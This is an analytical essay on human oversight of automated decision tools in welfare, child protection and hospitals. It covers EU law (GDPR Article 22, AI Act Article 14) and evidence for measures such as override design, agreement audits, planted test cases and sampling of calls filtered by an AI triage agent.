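Article 22 of the older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when a national law authorises the automation. The official guidance rejects "token" or "rubber-stamped" review, as Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, so an agency should not be able to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every result.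 The EU's Court of Justice went further in the 2023 SCHUFA case, ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in mid-2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The newer law is the AI Act, whose Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must supply a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

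- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14's requirements concern what people are able to do. A system could meet all of them even if staff had seven minutes per client and never overrode anything. The article requires a check by a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a database, with exceptions for police and border control.

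The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems in fields such as education and access to essential services (including public benefits and emergency triage) have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products that EU safety law regulates has until 2 August 2028.

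Older systems may have longer to comply. Under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market by its deadline is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. A job centre could therefore use an unaltered scoring tool for more than three further years, and a private company might never have to make one comply.

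### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies assign to them. In Green's view, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

The cases above support both claims. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even after a 20-hour course on AI, so being "aware" of automation bias is evidently not enough. As for responsibility, UnitedHealth said nH Predict didn't make coverage decisions, but STAT reported that staff had to keep close to its projections. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a speaker who complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

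The first claim is too sweeping, though. Green concedes that Allegheny's staff, who could check the family's records, caught many of the errors caused by the scoring fault. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) reports that nurses in the emergency departments studied by Taylor and colleagues identified critical patients more accurately with an AI tool. Defenders of oversight can cite this result too, but it shows that the tool helped the nurses, and Green's claim is about whether people can correct the tool. The bail study is more relevant and favours Green, because about nine in ten judges failed to improve on the algorithm.

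A second reply is correct that removing the human would leave the flawed algorithm in place and lose whatever corrections staff do make, but Green doesn't propose this. Green instead proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

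It's unclear whether public review would work any better. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of algorithms, focusing on its entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. They brought together eight people from the city administration, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how the system worked. The group identified possible hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful denials and decisions that citizens couldn't contest. Reviewers who had only the published description would therefore probably miss a good deal. The study was very small and identified potential hazards rather than documented harms, but Green's second stage has even less evidence behind it than the human oversight it would supplement.

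I think Green's first stage is right only in a weaker form, where an agency has to show that its own staff, working with its own screens and caseloads, catch enough mistakes.

 That burden of proof is reasonable, and the measures below are ways to meet it.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

| Measure | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the score | Laboratory and field studies, mixed | Time; first views harden |
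| Show only informative scores | Argument, based on field observation | A blank may look like an all-clear |
| State what the score omits | Laboratory work on a similar measure; hints from the field | Gives staff a stock objection |
| Cheap override with a short reason | Field records, but no trial | More mistaken overrides |
| Protected time | Field observation, but no trial | Staff hours |
| Separate team to screen alerts | Large field study, not fully randomised | Salaries; another place to lose a case |
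| Audits of agreement | Standard statistics | Expert reviewers' time |
| Planted test cases | Laboratory work and one accidental field test | Risk to real clients; lost trust |
| Workarounds as fault reports | Argument, with one field example | Staff may lose useful slack |
| Sampling of filtered-out cases | Argument | Reviewers' time |

### What staff see, and when

Staff who commit to a judgment before seeing the score can't start from the software's answer. They can then use the score as a second opinion, as the American teaching assistants did with the AI's draft comments. The dermatology physicians also answered first, but some still abandoned correct answers when the system was wrong, so judging first offers only partial protection.

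Having staff judge a case before they see the score can make the score useless. In Douglas County, where teams deliberated before opening the score, it changed almost nothing, whereas the Colorado teams that benefited saw it before their discussion. Judging first probably suits a task like marking, where a person can reach an answer alone and mainly needs a check. It suits call screening less well if the score is meant to direct attention to something in a thick file.

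Whatever the answer to that question, an agency that records staff's first judgements can count how often the score led them to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one. The dermatology researchers could report both numbers only because they had the physicians' first answers.

Showing only informative scores means leaving the screen blank when the number is unlikely to change a decision. How informative a score is depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score is among people who will have the outcome than among people who won't:

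new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a screener thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a family needs a visit, and would send an investigator at 50 percent. A score with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the chance to 44 percent, which doesn't change the decision. A score with a ratio of 2 raises it to 57 percent, and the family gets a visit. If the agency hid every score with a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, it would affect only decisions where the screener's own estimate was between about 44 and 56 percent.

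The AFST displays its score mostly for reports in the middle range, where staff say they disregard it. Hiding those scores would save staff some attention, but they might read a blank as "safe". A label such as "score does not help here" would reduce that risk. A screener with time for only one of two doubtful reports would still lose a sensible way to choose between them. The evidence shows only that staff ignore middling scores, so whether hiding them would improve decisions is a guess.

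Telling staff what the score omits shows them where they are likely to have information the model lacks. In hospitals, one such omission is a nurse's worry about a patient. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses in four hospital units rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, these ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. This doesn't prove that worry adds anything to a good model, because nurses may be worrying about a blood pressure reading that the model already uses. But a model based on patient records may well lack whatever else the nurse noticed.

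The best experimental support is for a slightly different measure, giving physicians cues about ChatGPT's likely accuracy, which improved their diagnoses. In the Colorado field trial, supervisors knew roughly what their score left out and their teams did well with the score, but nobody randomised who had that knowledge.

A general disclaimer may do more harm than good. The Douglas teams knew that their tool ignored the new report, and they used this to dismiss scores they disliked. Staff can check a more specific statement. If the screen listed whose records had contributed to a score, a screener could more easily spot records that shouldn't count, like those of the jailed father in Allegheny. But staff who know what raises a score can also manipulate it, which is why Allegheny told its staff so little.

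### Making it easier to disagree

Under the cost-of-override model, staff let more mistakes through as overriding takes more effort. An agency can reduce that effort by making accepting and overriding a recommendation take the same number of clicks, and by asking for a few words instead of a formal justification. A note such as "Father not in the household" takes five seconds to type and is more useful to the people who maintain the algorithm than a paragraph written to satisfy a manager. Picking a reason from a menu is quicker still, but a hurried doctor picks the first item, so the software should at least shuffle the order.

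An easy override also lets through more bad ones. Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding is hard | 10% | 1% | 99 |
| Overriding is easy, staff fairly selective | 40% | 3% | 87 |
| Overriding is easy, staff less selective | 40% | 5% | 105 |

Staff correct four times as many mistakes in both cases where overriding is easy, but in the last row the extra bad overrides outweigh the gain. Real systems show the same trade-off. Polish counsellors hardly ever overrode their system, which made overriding awkward, while doctors dismiss most medication alerts with a click or two, often inappropriately. These systems differ in too many ways to show how much the ease of overriding mattered.

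Making it easy to override the advice doesn't help if staff have no time to discover that it's wrong. Green, speaking of overseers in general, said they have many cases to review and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In Colorado, the score helped most with complicated reports, including those that teams discussed at length. That may be because the hard cases had more room for improvement, so it's weak evidence that longer discussions would help elsewhere.

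An office that sees 60 clients a day would need five extra hours of staff time a day to give each client five more minutes of protected time. Giving the extra minutes to only one client in five would take one hour. It makes sense to reserve this time for cases where the staff member's first judgement conflicts with the score, or where a mistake would be hard to reverse. Managers also have to keep the time free on busy days. Allegheny's screeners abandoned the full procedure when they were short-staffed.

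### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

A hospital can also keep most alerts away from busy ward staff altogether. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, did this with a model that estimates every hour whether a patient on an ordinary ward is likely to die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describe how it works:

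1. The model raises an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reaches 8 percent. That produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or ten in a hospital with 350.
2. Ward staff don't see the alert. A specially trained nurse working remotely reviews the patient's chart.
3. The remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. Rapid-response nurses are on duty day and night and have no regular patients of their own.
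4. The physician decides what to do, which can mean a move to intensive care or a conversation about palliative care. The remote nurse keeps checking that staff follow the procedure.

Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and February 2019, after a pilot at the other two. This allowed the researchers to compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one at hospitals still waiting for the programme. Within 30 days, 15.8 percent of the first group had died, compared with 20.4 percent of the second. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, the first group's risk of death was 16 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 22 percent). That is about three deaths avoided for every 1,000 ward patients.

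This is the strongest field result for any of the measures here, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the remote nurses. The hospitals also got trained response teams, standard procedures and better palliative care, and the study didn't randomise patients. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in treatment or monitoring that would explain the lower mortality, and they can't rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. Admissions to intensive care also fell slightly among patients who never triggered an alert, which an alert can't directly have caused. Mortality among those patients didn't rise, so the extra attention to flagged patients doesn't seem to have harmed the others.

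Other studies give a mixed picture of who should receive alerts:

- In an earlier randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, alerts went to a rapid-response team. Patients left hospital sooner, but the trial, which was much smaller than Kaiser's study, found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions.
- In Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, a British hospital sent abnormal vital signs straight to its response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, but this was a simple before-and-after comparison on two wards.
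- Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated score whose alerts went to the ward. Outcomes didn't change, and frontline nurses largely ignored it.
- Verma and colleagues' Canadian study of a system called CHARTwatch, which the 2026 review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes, covered 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 on comparison units. Ward nurses used the risk information directly, including to decide who should look after which patients. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1 to 1.6 percent on the general medicine units and from 2.1 to 1.9 percent on the others.

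The Canadian result suggests that ward staff can use alerts well if the hospital gives them a clear plan for responding, so a separate team isn't the only answer.

Using a separate team to protect frontline staff from interruptions is expensive. Kaiser spread the expense over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues warn that many others may not be able to do the same. Sepsis Watch at Duke needed nurses for a single emergency department. The team also takes on the work it spares others. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) describes a nurse-led team in the endocrinology division that intercepts hundreds of patient messages a week, which spared the doctors but shifted a substantial workload onto the nurses.

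### Auditing agreement

Whatever arrangement an institution chooses, it needs to know when staff accept wrong advice. Most reviews start with overrides, because those cases have a written reason. Someone also has to review cases in which staff followed the advice and nothing unusual happened.

The institution checks accepted recommendations by drawing a random sample and having experienced reviewers decide those cases again without seeing the score or the original decision. The reviewers should work from the recorded call or the full chart, because the mistake may be in the answers that staff entered. They should also use only what was known at the time, because a sound decision can still turn out badly.

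If the reviewers find no errors, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the true error rate. When the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is

(1 − p)^n

Setting the probability of finding no errors in n cases to 5 percent and solving for the true error rate gives roughly 3/n. With 300 cases and no errors, the institution can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. With 30 cases and no errors, the limit is about 10 percent, which is hardly worth reporting. One error among 300 cases raises the limit from about 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

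Even with an error rate below 1 percent, an agency that accepts 20,000 recommendations a year could have nearly 200 errors. The 1 percent limit holds only if the reviewers recognise every mistake. If they catch only four in five, the limit rises to 1.25 percent. It also applies only to the group sampled, so an agency that wants the same assurance for Black and white families separately needs 300 cases from each.

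Auditing both kinds of decision shows what staff contribute. Suppose staff accept 9,000 recommendations and override 1,000, and reviewers examine 300 of each.

| | Cases | Advice wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong advice | Estimated right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,000 | 6 of 300 (2%) | 180 | 8,820 |
| Overridden | 1,000 | 120 of 300 (40%) | 400 | 600 |

Staff overrides increased the number of errors from an estimated 580, had the software been used alone, to 780. Staff corrected 400 of the software's 580 wrong recommendations (69 percent) but also overturned 600 right ones.

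If all errors are treated as equally serious, the audit of overrides alone shows that staff made things worse here, because fewer than half of their overrides were right. The audit of agreements gives a rough estimate of how much wrong advice staff missed, since six errors in 300 are compatible with anything from about 70 to 390 among the 9,000. An agency that audited only agreements would have found a 2 percent error rate and concluded that there was no problem.

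### Planted test cases

Audits are slow when mistakes are rare, so an institution can plant cases with advice it knows is wrong and count how many of those cases staff catch. Airports do something like this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

The Allegheny scoring fault was an accidental test of this kind, and researchers learned more from it about how staff respond to wrong scores than they could have from the override log. Nobody should run such a test deliberately on real families, because a false flag seems to have made an investigation more likely, and a missing one could have left a child in danger. Planted cases should be either invented or old cases with the names changed, and somebody has to intercept them before they take up a bed or an investigator's time. The institution must also keep them out of the records it uses to train the next model.

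Staff who know that some cases are fake might dismiss a strange but real emergency as a test. If nobody tells them about the tests, they will be angry when they find out, and they may stop reporting their own mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to announce that tests occur, keep them rare, and report results for the whole team rather than individuals. Staff will be a little more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate will be somewhat too high.

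Small teams can't learn much from planted cases. If staff catch around half of them, it takes about 100 planted cases to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. A busy call centre could handle that many in a year, but an office with two caseworkers could not.

### Workarounds as fault reports

Staff often know about a system's faults long before an audit finds them, because they have been working around them. De Troya and colleagues use an approach from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure of control in the whole system, including its rules, its software and the feedback its managers receive, instead of looking first for an operator's error. On this view, a caseworker who adds points before the holidays has revealed that the questionnaire covers too short a period.

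It is difficult to get staff to disclose workarounds, but American aviation has a good model. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have sent confidential incident reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. A hospital or welfare agency could similarly have someone outside the line of management collect reports, and promise not to discipline anyone for a workaround they disclose, unless they acted recklessly or for personal gain. The organisation would need to ask frontline staff directly. The study behind the Avola workshops included municipal staff who managed the algorithm or its governance, but no caseworkers who used it.

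What happens next should depend on the workaround.

Some workarounds are legitimate, and all staff should know about them. Many of the Pennsylvania trainees didn't know that they could suppress the sepsis alert, and would have known if there had been a line about it on the screen. The British out-of-hours managers agreed that dying patients could skip the questions, and they could have written that exception into the software.

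Other workarounds help one client at another's expense, such as coaching people on the assessment form so they pass the cut-off for housing. Publishing the method would be fairer than leaving it to the few caseworkers who know it, but it would inflate everyone's scores. It's better to fix the gap in the form and have someone with no stake in the result rescore a sample of assessments.

When a workaround compensates for a real fault, the agency should repair the system before asking staff to stop. If Wisconsin had stopped caseworkers from raising scores before it fixed the questionnaire, the child who became depressed every winter would have lost the extra support.

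There is little direct evidence that this approach improves outcomes. Duke changed its rules after hearing how the Sepsis Watch nurses worked, but nobody measured the effect on patients. Staff also have reason to hesitate to tell managers about a workaround, because managers can then take it away, even if they sincerely promised not to punish anyone for it.

### Cases that never reach staff

All these measures apply only to cases that somebody has seen. At Kaiser's threshold, the model caught 49 percent of the patients who deteriorated. The other 51 percent generated no alert for the remote nurses to review. However well the nurses handle the alerts they receive, these patients depend on ward staff to notice that they are deteriorating.

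AI agents that answer and filter phone calls raise the same problem. On 3 December, Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute would extend Sage, an AI voice agent built by Ellipsis Health, to all eight of its North Carolina locations. Sage collects details from callers and filters out requests that aren't clinical. A pilot had cut the share of calls routed directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, from 75 percent to 26 percent according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, who also gives a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year.

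That should help if nurses have been spending their mornings on appointment changes. But as Yesil points out, a drop in calls doesn't mean that decisions are safer, and the software has to pick up subtle symptoms. A patient on chemotherapy might ring to move an appointment and mention feeling a bit warm. A low-grade fever in such a patient can signal a life-threatening infection.

Out of 1,000 calls, 750 used to go directly to a nurse and 260 now do. Some of the 490 that no longer do may reach a nurse later, but suppose the agent wrongly treats five of them as administrative and no nurse receives them. The nurses can't override those decisions, so the errors wouldn't appear in their override log or in an audit of the calls they handled. The results of both could even improve, because the nurses would have more time for each patient who got through.

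Duke would need to sample the filtered-out calls separately. Listening to 300 random recordings at four minutes each would take nurses 20 hours, less than 0.3 percent of the projected saving. Finding no missed symptoms would put the rate below about 1 percent, which still allows for nearly five in those 490 calls. For a danger this serious, Duke might want assurance that the rate is below one in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 calls with no missed symptoms, or 200 hours of listening.

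The hospital could find mistakes faster by also searching where they are likely to be. Nurses could review every filtered call from a patient who had chemotherapy in the past two weeks, or any transcript that mentions fever or chills. The hospital could also check which filtered callers went to an emergency department within two days. These searches would miss the patient who said "a bit warm" and stayed at home, so the hospital would still need the random sample, which is also the only way to get an overall rate of mistakes.

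The same approach works for lists. A school could add two or three pupils chosen at random from outside the high-risk group to each counsellor's list, without marking which they are. A child protection agency could arrange a second, independent reading of a few reports closed under a low-risk default. These checks take time from cases the model ranks as more urgent, so there should be few of them, but without them the institution has to trust that the filter is right about everyone else.
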